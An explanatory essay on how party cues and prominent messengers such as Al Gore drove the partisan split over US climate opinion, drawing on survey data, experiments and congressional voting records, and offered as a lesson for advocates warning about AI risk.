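# Partisan messengers and the polarization of climate change as a warning for AI risk

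## How voters take positions from politicians

American opinion on an issue often divides by party after politicians take it up. Climate change is the usual example. In 1997 Democrats and Republicans held nearly the same views on it. Their views diverged over the following decades, while the best-known advocates of climate action were Democrats, above all former vice president Al Gore. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction. Some people who work on AI safety worry that opinion on this risk will also divide by party if politicians from one party become the best-known people warning about it.

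Much of the early money and staff in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and customers lost access to billions of dollars. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. A year after the collapse, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Many in the industry blamed board members with ties to the movement. AI safety groups have since wanted other messengers (the people or groups the public sees making the case on an issue), and politicians are the obvious candidates. Reporters already follow them and they can write laws, but they also belong to political parties.

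In political science, an elite cue is a signal of where a politician or party stands that voters use to form their own views. An in-party cue comes from the voter's own party and an out-party cue from the opposing one. Backlash here means that a voter moves away from a position because the opposing party supports it. A Republican who hears a Democrat argue for a bill and doesn't change her view has ignored an out-party cue, which is much less worrying than backlash.

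### Sorting and polarization

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. Polarization means that the two parties' views on an issue grow further apart. Sorting means that people's views line up more closely with their party, which can happen even if the overall spread of opinion stays the same.

Sorting widens the gap between parties without changing what the country as a whole wants. Suppose 100 voters, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, are asked how deep a cut in emissions they want. In each party, 25 say 40 percent and 25 say 60 percent. Ten years later, all the voters who want 60 percent are Democrats and all those who want 40 percent are Republicans. The party gap on whether the cut should be more than half has grown from 0 to 100 points, but each option has as many supporters as before.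 This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if enough voters switched parties.

If the Democrats then move to 90 percent and the Republicans to 10, the parties stand 80 points apart instead of 20. This is polarization without further sorting, because views already lined up with party as closely as they could. The yes-or-no question does not detect the change, because it shows a 100-point party gap both before and after.

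### Zaller's two steps

The most influential account of how cues reach voters comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* set out the Receive-Accept-Sample model. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. Then she accepts it or rejects it. When a pollster calls, she answers from whatever accepted considerations come to mind, which is the "sample" part. For a change of opinion the first two steps do the work, and the chance of change is their product:

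chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow politics closely receive more political messages, but they are also better at rejecting the ones that don't suit them. The reason, according to the "resistance axiom" in *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university handout, is that people resist an argument that conflicts with their predispositions only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a voter who doesn't know which party favors a bill can't oppose the bill because of that party's support.

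Suppose Democratic leaders come out for a new law on which nobody yet has an opinion. The figures below are invented.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Democrats: accept it | Democrats: persuaded | Republicans: accept it | Republicans: persuaded | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% | 70% | 7% | 1 point |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
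| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% | 63 points |

The most attentive partisans disagree most about the law, while inattentive voters of both parties barely hear about it. The Republicans most likely to be persuaded are moderately attentive. They follow the news enough to hear the message but not enough to discount it.

The 63-point gap in this table comes from Democrats following their leaders while attentive Republicans declined to. No Republican turned against the law because Democrats backed it. A wide party gap among well-informed voters is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the messenger drove anyone away. If Republican leaders then put out an opposing message, attentive Republicans accept it, attentive Democrats reject it, and the gap grows again. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) models this case, in which two opposing streams of messages compete and the louder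 one reaches more of the inattentive voters.

Opinion data fit the pattern quite well. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), a reassessment of Zaller's own book, uses a 2008 survey of registered voters in which party differences were largest among the best informed, on global warming as well as on taxes, abortion and Iraq. In the best-informed quarter of the sample, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. It is hard to see what connects the two positions apart from party. Views of the budget deficit are even harder to reconcile with the idea that well-informed people reason their way to their opinions. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem under George W. Bush but less likely under Barack Obama, and this reversal was largest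 among the people who knew most about politics.

Snapshots like these can't show that a message is what persuaded people, as Zaller concedes. His better evidence is how liberals' views of the Vietnam War changed between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, in line with the prominent pro-war message of the time, while highly informed liberals turned against it as a less prominent antiwar message began to circulate. If liberals had simply been thinking the war through, the two groups would have had no reason to move in opposite directions.

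In his reassessment, Zaller also retracts much of his earlier argument. Politicians often choose their positions by guessing what voters will later punish, so they are sometimes following voters when they appear to lead them. Partisans who adopt a leader's position may not care much about it. Citing work by Gabriel Lenz, Zaller writes that they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." And on issues that people feel strongly about, most clearly abortion, some change party and keep their opinion. Among the best-informed people in one long-running panel study, the correlation between party and abortion views rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels analyzed the study and concluded that women in particular tended to switch parties rather than views. This kind of sorting, also shown in the invented example, seems less likely on an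 issue where few voters have firm opinions to begin with, and cues can have more influence there.

### Experiments on cues and arguments

Experiments can separate the effect of a party cue from everything else a voter knows. In the best-known set, reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a fake newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real program, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other was harsher than almost any real program, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of a year and a half. The report attributed the plan to either House Democrats or House Republicans, with 95 percent of that party supposedly backing it and 10 percent of the other.

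Students' ratings of the plan depended almost entirely on which party backed it. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated it 5.46 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did, while conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The plan's content had no detectable effect of its own on how liberals and conservatives divided. Yet these students ranked party last among the influences on their opinion. In a second study, liberals given no party information preferred the generous plan to the harsh one (4.75 to 3.31), so they could tell the two apart. Other liberals, told that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, preferred the harsh plan (5.00 to 3.20). A third study found the reverse among conservatives, who preferred the harsh plan when given no party labels and the generous one when told that Republicans backed it. Those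 given party labels said they had read the text as closely as those given none, and they remembered as much of it.

These numbers are striking, but the samples were small and unusual. Cohen recruited students with strong partisan views, 79 of them in the first study and 31 in the third, and asked about a plan none of them had heard of. The main experiments also told students what both parties thought, so the results can't show whether students were following their own party or reacting against the other. One finding that Cohen had not predicted is more encouraging. Students on both sides rated a plan higher when it went against its backers' reputation. With Republican sponsors, the generous version scored 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. A messenger who seems to be arguing against type may therefore get some extra credit.

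Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, measured the effect of an endorsement from a voter's own party leader separately from that of an endorsement from the other party's leader. During the 2008 presidential campaign, he asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Obama and John McCain took the same position. According to his later summary, the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014), he randomly assigned each person to read the policy alone, with Obama's support, or with McCain's. Support from their own party's candidate had no measurable effect. Support from the other party's candidate made people more likely to oppose the policy than members of their own party who had read it with no name attached, which is the comparison needed to test for backlash. In a further experiment, President Bush's endorsement did not change Republicans'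 views but made Democrats more opposed. Party labels without a politician's name did not have this effect.

The missing in-party effect is odd, given how large the combined effect was in Cohen's studies. Perhaps many partisans already knew their own candidate's position by that point in the campaign and so learned nothing new from the experiment. Either way, the result isn't enough to conclude that leaders can't persuade their own voters.

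Later work suggests that arguments can persuade voters even when their party's leader takes the opposite position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether knowing a leader's position makes followers less receptive to arguments against it, and published the results as *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They surveyed more than 5,000 people in September 2021, all of whom had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020, according to *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an account by two of the researchers from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Each person gave opinions on 5 of 24 issues after seeing Trump's or Biden's position, a short argument against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence,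 and some of them also read that Trump supported its use.

In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), learning their leader's position changed voters' opinions, often by more than reading an argument did. But across issues and demographic groups, the argument persuaded voters about as much when they knew their leader disagreed with it as when they didn't know. Voters seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and add them together. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results.

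This is good news for anyone with an argument to make, but the study has limits. Participants saw the leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media would normally supply. More importantly for the choice of messengers, the arguments did not come from a politician of the opposing party. The study shows that a Republican can still be receptive to a case for regulation when Trump opposes it, but not how she would respond if a Democratic senator made the same case.

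Clear information about a policy may also reduce people's reliance on party cues. It did so in research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), while encouragement to think harder made no measurable difference. But Cohen's students had plenty of detail about the policy and disregarded it.

### The price of an endorsement

In November 2025, Politico and the polling firm Public First estimated, in dollars, how much voters' views of a bill depend on who supports or opposes it. They showed 2,051 American adults pairs of imaginary bills. According to Newsmax (2025), each bill listed only a measurable effect, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and who supported or opposed it. The pollsters varied both at random so they could calculate how large an effect would offset a given endorsement or objection.

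The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025) reports that the typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 for one that only Republican lawmakers backed. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would accept $61 for a bill that Democrats backed, but would support a bill endorsed only by Trump if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. These voters would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or 40 cents off the price of eggs, to avoid a bill he endorsed.

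Newsmax took the poll to show that Republicans would pay almost twice as much for their side's policies as Democrats would for theirs. That seems to compare the $65 that a friendly endorsement added with the $33 that a hostile one took away. The like-for-like figures, $65 and $61, are nearly equal. A more useful comparison is among Harris voters, for whom their own party's backing added nearly twice as much as Trump's took away. Both cues mattered here, whereas only the hostile one did in Nicholson's experiments.

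Endorsements of candidates can look more harmful. A later Politico poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026), found that in the closest congressional races, backing from many prominent politicians and interest groups could lose a candidate far more support than it gained. But voters choosing between candidates are already choosing between parties, so the poll is a poor guide to what happens when politicians endorse a position on an issue.

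### Do out-party cues cause backlash?

Nicholson's results and the $33 penalty both look like backlash, but other experiments find the reverse. In *Updating amidst Disagreement*, Anthony Fowler and William Howell report that partisans openly consider the other side's position when they know their own party's view and can answer on a continuous scale instead of for or against. Hertz (2021) repeated their experiment on the minimum wage. For each extra dollar the opposing party's leader favored, people wanted a minimum wage 22 cents higher, the same shift their own leader produced. Similar tests on national security spending and an infrastructure bill showed no significant effect in either direction.

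The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they asked different questions. A Democrat who is told that Trump supports a bill, and little else except that it cuts her taxes by $20, may reasonably suspect that there is more in it. If that suspicion is why she opposes the bill, a fuller description could change her mind, but it would not if she opposes the bill simply because she dislikes Trump. A minimum wage of a given number of dollars leaves much less to guess at. Both sets of experiments could therefore be right, and backlash would be most likely when voters know very little about a proposal but a lot about the person promoting it. This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, it is a concern for AI risk, which is unfamiliar to most voters.

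The choice of politician probably matters too. The politicians who set off backlash in these studies were presidents and presidential nominees, and nearly everyone has feelings about them. A senator few voters could name might not provoke any backlash.

All these experiments measured opinion shortly after a brief exposure, but the person most associated with an issue may be on the news for twenty years. Repetition could turn a small effect into a large one, or voters could stop noticing. Experiments this short can't show which happens, which is why much of the argument relies on the historical record and on work such as Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's study of news coverage, which links Democratic cues to Republican doubt about climate change.

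## The party gap in US climate opinion since the Kyoto debate

In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration set out to build public support for the Kyoto treaty, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions that governments planned to sign in Japan that December. The campaign began on October 6 with a televised White House conference. Four big television networks ran 224 stories on global warming in the last three months of the year, up from 12 in the previous three. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore argued that warming was a real threat, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt.

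Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, measured opinion before and after this debate. They interviewed 688 adults by telephone in the three weeks before the conference, then asked a fresh sample of 725 the same questions between late December and mid-February. Nationally, almost nothing changed. The share of people who thought the world had probably been getting warmer went from 77 to 79 percent. But strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart on all four questions for which the paper gives party figures.

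| Percent who agree | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Party gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73 → 87 | 68 → 69 | 5 → 18 |
| The world will get warmer | 75 → 77 | 66 → 55 | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by US businesses | 88 → 94 | 84 → 80 | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that get US aid should have to cut pollution | 74 → 84 | 67 → 70 | 7 → 14 |

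Democrats account for nearly all the change on whether warming had already happened, while Republicans account for most of the change on whether it would happen in the future. Averaged over the four questions, Democrats moved 8 points toward Clinton's position and Republicans moved about 3 points away from it.

The Republican drop from 66 to 55 percent looks most like backlash, but the surveys included only 81 strong Republicans the first time and 89 the second. A rough calculation gives the 11-point drop a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could easily be chance. The Democrats' 14-point rise on past warming is slightly larger than its margin of about 11 points. The growth in the party gap on any single question is within the range of chance. All four gaps grew, which is stronger evidence of a real change, but weaker than the same result from four separate surveys because the same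 people answered every question.

*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an earlier summary by the same researchers in Resources, separates people by how much they said they knew about the subject. Among those who said they knew little or nothing, the party gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who claimed more knowledge, it grew only from 9 to 11. This appears to be the opposite of Zaller's pattern, in which the best-informed partisans disagree most. One possible explanation is that the coverage was heavy enough to reach people who normally hear little about politics, and that they had no settled view of warming to protect. But dividing such small groups in two leaves only a few dozen people in each, too few to rely on this result.

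Clinton had little room to win more people over, because 88 percent of Americans already wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses before the campaign began. He may have strengthened existing support more than he added supporters. The share of people who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9 to 11 percent, an increase that Krosnick and colleagues put at more than five million people.

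### Which party moved, and when

The polling firm Gallup has the longest record of climate opinion by party. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives Gallup's yearly figures up to 2016, and the firm's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* adds a survey from March 2026. The table shows the percentages of respondents who said the effects of global warming had already begun, and who said rising temperatures were due more to human activity than to natural changes.

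| Year | Effects have begun: Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 | not asked | not asked | – |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 | 75 | 46 | 29 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 | 84 | 43 | 41 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 | 90 | 28 | 62 |

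Between 1997 and 2007, the party gap on whether the effects of climate change had begun grew by 20 points. Democrats accounted for 18 of those points, while Republicans barely moved. Gore's climate film came out in 2006, near the end of this period. The shift on human causes was more even. Between 2001, when that series starts, and 2007, Democrats rose 5 points and Republicans fell 7.

The gap grew fastest between 2007 and 2010. The share of Republicans who said the effects of global warming had begun fell from 46 to 29 percent, while the Democratic share ended where it started. Belief in human causes fell in both parties, but about twice as far among Republicans. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults for each of these polls, so a party's figure can be several points off in any one year, but a fall of 15 or 17 points is too large to be explained by sampling error.

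The trend after 2010 is harder to interpret. Republicans recovered much of the lost ground by 2016 and then lost it again, and they are now within 3 points of their 2010 levels on both questions. Democrats have risen by 12 points on one question and 22 on the other. Democrats therefore account for nearly all of the gap's growth since 2010, but Republicans account for most of its growth since 2016. Starting from 2016 makes the Republican decline look larger, however, because the share of Republicans who blamed human activity had jumped from 35 to 43 percent in the previous twelve months.

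Other surveys fit the first reading better. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans now say warming is mostly due to human activity. The Democratic share is slightly higher than in 2016 and the Republican share is the same. Pew's figures are lower than Gallup's in both parties, probably because Pew also records people who see no solid evidence of warming or aren't sure. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate*, which compares 2003, 2013 and 2023, also shows that the share of Republicans who attribute warming to human activity fell in the first decade and held roughly steady in the second, while the Democratic share kept rising.

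Democrats have become much more worried as well as more convinced. From 2009 to 2016, an average of 49 percent told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming. Since 2017, the average has been 69 percent. Much of the increase came quickly. Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* reports a nine-point jump in the year to early 2017, which included Donald Trump's election. Among Republicans, the average fell from 15 percent in the earlier period to 11 percent since, with a record low of 6 percent in 2026.

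The two parties moved at different times, with a long rise among Democrats and a sharp fall among Republicans. An explanation of the split has to account for both changes, and a theory about backlash could explain only the fall.

The parties also moved apart on many issues besides climate. Gallup compared 24 issues, and the gap did not clearly shrink on any of them over the twenty years. It grew a great deal on several, including abortion, immigration, gun laws and the power of the federal government. Climate ranked near the top, but some of its gap would probably have appeared no matter who had championed the issue.

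Republicans are still less skeptical about warming itself than about its cause. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said there was solid evidence of rising temperatures. The question is the closest recent match to one asked before the Kyoto campaign, when 73 percent of strong Democrats and 68 percent of strong Republicans said warming was probably happening. The comparison is loose because "solid evidence" is a higher bar than "probably" and the later survey covers all partisans, not only strong ones.

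The party gap is wider among college graduates. Dunlap and colleagues pooled Gallup's surveys from 2009 to 2016 and found that 64 percent of Democrats without a college degree thought the effects of warming had begun, compared with 35 percent of Republicans without one. Among graduates, the figures were 81 and 36 percent, which widened the gap from 29 points to 45. The gap was wider still among people who said they understood global warming well, at 76 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans. Whatever happened among less informed people in the autumn of 1997, these later data follow Zaller's pattern, with the widest gaps among people who were educated or confident in their understanding.

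In Pew's 2026 survey, about four in ten Republicans under 30 said humans were the main cause of warming, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over. Democrats' views hardly varied with age.

### Votes in Congress

Politicians began to divide well before voters did. Environmental laws once passed with hardly any opposition. No senator voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, and the House passed further amendments in 1990 by 401 votes to 25 (Guber 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the 1990 amendments. In 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

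The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental advocacy group, has scored members of Congress from 0 to 100 since 1970 on how often they vote the way it wants. In 1980, House Democrats averaged 54 and House Republicans 37, according to Environmental Health News (2021). By 2016, the averages were 94 and 5, according to Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*. Senate Republicans averaged 14 in 2016 and 1 in 2017, their lowest score on record, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*. For 2025, the League of Conservation Voters' *National Environmental Scorecard* gives Democratic leaders an average of 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House, and Republican leaders 2 in the Senate and 0 in the House.

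Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, traces the party gap in environmental voting through every Congress from 1969 to 2016. Democrats scored higher from the start, but most members of both parties initially had mixed records. The gap then widened gradually, and by the Kyoto campaign, party had predicted members' environmental votes increasingly well for about two decades.

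Geography can't be the main explanation for the party gap in the Senate, even though Democrats lost the South and the oil states. Karol compared senators from different parties who represented the same state, and so answered to the same voters. The gap within those pairs was about as wide as the gap in the Senate as a whole, and it grew in the same way.

The scores exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the League chooses which votes to count and usually leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports. Many of the 2016 votes were on Republican attempts to undo President Barack Obama's rules, and such votes are bound to split the parties. The 2025 House score even includes a bill on voter registration. But Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, found the same pattern using only House votes on climate from 2007 to 2021. The parties were already far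 apart in 2007 and moved further apart, and members who regularly broke with their party on climate became extremely rare.

Republican voters are more divided on climate change than Republican politicians. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 31 percent of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 87 percent of Democrats. But 54 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to take part in international efforts to address it.

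### Climate law after the split

The first big attempt at a national climate law came during the years when Republican concern about climate change was falling fastest. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic sponsors, would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Although Democrats held the presidency, the House and the Senate, the bill died in the Senate in 2010.

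Republican opposition was only part of the reason. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, many of them from places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. It passed the House only because some Republicans voted for it. Egan and Mullin write that Senate negotiators spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans.

For the next decade, federal climate policy depended mostly on who was president. Obama limited power plant emissions and tightened fuel-economy standards without Congress. Trump reversed many of Obama's policies, and Biden began reversing Trump's on his first day in office. Several Republican-led states also rolled back clean energy laws that Republican officials had once supported.

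The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 broke the deadlock in Congress without a single Republican vote. Egan and Mullin call it the most consequential federal climate law up to that time. Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate was split 50–50, so they needed every Democrat, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, one of the most coal-dependent states. Manchin won concessions that environmental justice groups disliked, but the groups' allies in Congress voted for the bill anyway.

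Egan and Mullin argue that polarization helped make the 2022 climate law possible. As the parties moved apart, each also became more united. Democrats lost seats in places that relied on fossil fuels and won seats in places with many educated professionals, whose jobs are less threatened by a move to clean energy. Climate rose on the party's agenda, and it became harder for a Democrat to break ranks. A united party can pass a law that a larger but divided one could not. In 2010 Democrats had far more senators and still failed to pass Waxman-Markey, which supports the argument. But this is only one comparison, and the bills also differed in substance. Waxman-Markey would have put a price on emissions, while the 2022 law relied heavily on subsidies, which are easier to vote for.

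They also expected clean energy to win some protection in Republican states. Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas alone had 38 percent of the country's clean power capacity, and the industry's workers and owners would have reason to lobby their representatives. Republican counties also face more risk from floods and fires, so their politicians might fund defenses without mentioning climate change. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood defenses while blocking policies to cut emissions.

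In 2025 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and they used reconciliation to repeal part of the Inflation Reduction Act. The League of Conservation Voters, which campaigned against the repeal, says the new law "gutted" the act's climate and clean energy provisions. Local clean energy interests did not stop the repeal. The Senate delegations from Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas each averaged 0 or 1 on the League's 2025 scorecard, which counted the final vote on the repeal twice.

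Egan and Mullin were right that a united party in power can act on a polarized issue, but its opponents can do the same once they are united and in power. Egan and Mullin had also noted that American policies usually need support from both parties to last. The main provisions of the 2022 law lasted about three years before the other party had the votes to cut them back.

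## Al Gore as the face of climate change

A popular explanation for the party split on climate change is that Al Gore provoked a backlash among Republicans who already disliked him.

Gore first learned about global warming as an undergraduate from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study it. According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he led House hearings against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research and stayed involved whenever climate came up in Washington. In 1992, as a senator, he published a book on the environment, *Earth in the Balance*, and became Bill Clinton's running mate. The Sierra Club and other environmental groups that had mostly kept out of party politics endorsed the ticket. As vice president, Gore flew to Kyoto in 1997 to rescue the treaty talks on their last day. He lost the 2000 presidential election to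 George W. Bush.

After leaving office, Gore traveled the country giving a slide show about global warming. It became the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened across the United States in June 2006, played in more than a thousand theaters and won an Academy Award. In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

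AI Impacts describes Gore as the key figure in an alliance between environmentalists, climate scientists and Democrats in Congress, and argues that environmentalists never seriously looked for an equally prominent Republican. But Gore wanted Republican support. In a 2006 interview, replayed in NPR's *Al Gore talks about the evolution of 'An Inconvenient Truth'* (2026), he said his one objective was for most politicians in both parties to "start competing with one another" over solutions. His advocacy group later paid for an advertisement that paired the Democrat Nancy Pelosi with the Republican Newt Gingrich.

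### The Breakthrough Institute's argument

The best-known case against Gore comes from Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that promotes technological solutions to climate change. In their New York Times op-ed *Global Warming Scare Tactics* (2014), they wrote that Gore's film had "contributed to public backlash and division." The columnist David Brooks had blamed Gore in the same newspaper two years earlier, in a piece that Legal Planet's *Really, David Brooks?* (2012) quotes and disputes.

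When the climate blogger Joe Romm objected to the op-ed, Nordhaus and Shellenberger set out their evidence in the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014). Between 2006 and 2008, the party gap in Gallup's surveys grew from 24 to 35 points on whether people worried about global warming at least a fair amount, and from 36 to 41 points on whether humans were its main cause. In Pew's surveys, the gap grew from 26 to 31 points on human causes and from 30 to 35 on whether warming was a very serious problem.

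Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale, told an interviewer that Gore's film moved many viewers, but that at least as many other people rejected its message because they had disliked Gore for years. He said that many of the people most dismissive of climate change still think of Gore when they think of global warming. Leiserowitz knows the survey data well, but he gave no figures in the interview. Some people who name Gore when a pollster asks what comes to mind may reject climate policy for other reasons.

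The institute makes a more modest claim than the popular one. Nordhaus and Shellenberger accept that party leaders divided first and voters followed, so the film could only have widened an existing split. They also blame frightening messages, the main target of their op-ed, and the solutions that environmentalists usually attach to them. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahan and colleagues in which people who first read an article about limiting carbon emissions divided more sharply over climate science than people who had read something unrelated. People who read about nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet) divided less. A Republican who disliked regulation might therefore have rejected the film's message whoever delivered it.

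### What the film did to its viewers

Nolan (2010) surveyed moviegoers and students for *“An Inconvenient Truth” Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*. After seeing the film, viewers knew more about climate change, worried more about it and were more willing to cut their own emissions. But a follow-up a month later found little change in what they did, according to *Ten years on*, a review of the research in The Conversation.

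*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) looked at behavior directly, using records of 12,902 carbon offsets (payments to projects that reduce emissions) sold by the nonprofit Carbonfund. Jacobsen also had a list of the 1,389 zip codes where *An Inconvenient Truth* played. He compared purchases in zip codes within ten miles of a showing with purchases farther away, before and after the film opened. If something else had raised offset sales across the country that summer, they should have risen in both groups.

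In June and July 2006, purchases near the theaters rose by about 50 percent relative to purchases elsewhere. Purchases in both places followed similar trends before the film opened and after it left theaters, so the film probably caused the increase. Purchases didn't rise again a year later, when the first offsets expired, so most of the new buyers apparently didn't renew. Jacobsen calculates that the film produced only 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth about $16,000.

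The film played more often in places that had voted Democratic in 2004, so he also checked whether its effect depended on how a county had voted. The estimated effect was larger in more conservative areas, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about conservative areas, though the buyers there may have been liberals. The result also can't rule out a backlash, because the average zip code in the data recorded about one purchase every eight months, and people who never buy offsets can't react against the film by buying fewer.

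In a December 2008 experiment, 274 students at two Midwestern universities watched one of four versions of a short clip from the film, all with the same words. Gore gave the talk in one version, an actor playing a Harvard climate scientist gave it in two, and an unseen narrator read it in the fourth. Students who watched Gore were about as willing to seek more information, discuss the subject or persuade their friends as students who watched the actor. They were more willing to discuss it than students who heard the narrator.

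This is the most direct evidence on the messenger's effect, and it does not suggest that Gore did any harm. But the groups were small, and the results do not separate Republicans from Democrats. The average student had also been about 12 when Gore ran for president, and older Republicans had more reason to dislike him.

### Republicans who only heard about it

Most people who saw the film in a theater had paid to hear Al Gore talk about global warming, so neither the audience as a whole nor the Republicans in it were typical of the country. Howell found the same problem with a later British climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, whose viewers were already far more concerned and better informed than the general public. Even among them, the increase in concern after watching the film had faded 10 to 14 weeks later.

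The theater audience was also small. By the end of July 2006 the film had taken about $20 million in the United States, or roughly 3 million viewers at typical ticket prices, which is 1 percent of the population. Jacobsen notes that the share of Americans who told Pew that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 percent in June to 50 percent in July. Even if every viewer had changed their mind, they would account for only about one point of that nine-point rise. If the film caused the rest, it did so through news coverage and conversation.

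Any backlash would have spread through news about Gore, reaching people who never saw his film. Suppose that 2 in every 100 Republicans saw the film and it won both of them over to climate action, while news about Gore turned 5 of the other 98 against it. A study of viewers would find that the film persuaded everyone who saw it, even though Republican support for climate action had fallen by 3 percentage points.

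Republicans heard a lot about Gore. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula report in *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, published in The Conversation, that he appeared in 48 percent of Fox News stories on climate change in 2006 and 57 percent in 2007. The figures were 13 and 17 percent for major newspapers, and 16 and 23 percent for network television. Jim Inhofe, the Senate's leading climate skeptic, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 1 percent in 2007.

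For a Fox viewer, climate change was very often a story about Al Gore. This makes backlash plausible, especially since the best experimental evidence for it concerns nationally known politicians. But the figures measure how often viewers could have seen him, not how they reacted. Republicans were also getting cues from their own side. When an interviewer asked President Bush whether he would see Gore's film, he replied, "Doubt it," according to the History News Network.

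### The party gap before and after the film

More than half of the rise in the party gap on whether the effects of warming had begun came before *An Inconvenient Truth*, so the film cannot have caused most of that rise. According to the Gallup figures in Dunlap and colleagues, the gap grew from 4 points in 1997 to 41 in 2010, and it had already reached 25 in March 2006, shortly before the film came out. The gap barely moved in the year after the film's release, then grew by 10 points by March 2008.

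The jump between 2007 and 2008 is the best support in this series for Nordhaus and Shellenberger's argument, since it came in the year of Gore's Nobel Prize. But Democrats accounted for 6 of the 10 points, and a backlash would appear only in the Republican figures.

| Percent of Republicans who say | March 2006 | March 2008 | March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have begun | 45 | 42 | 29 |
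| Humans are the main cause | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Most scientists believe warming is occurring | 55 | 54 | 38 |
| Warming will seriously threaten them in their lifetime | 23 | 26 | 16 |
| They worry a great deal about it | 19 | 21 | 11 |
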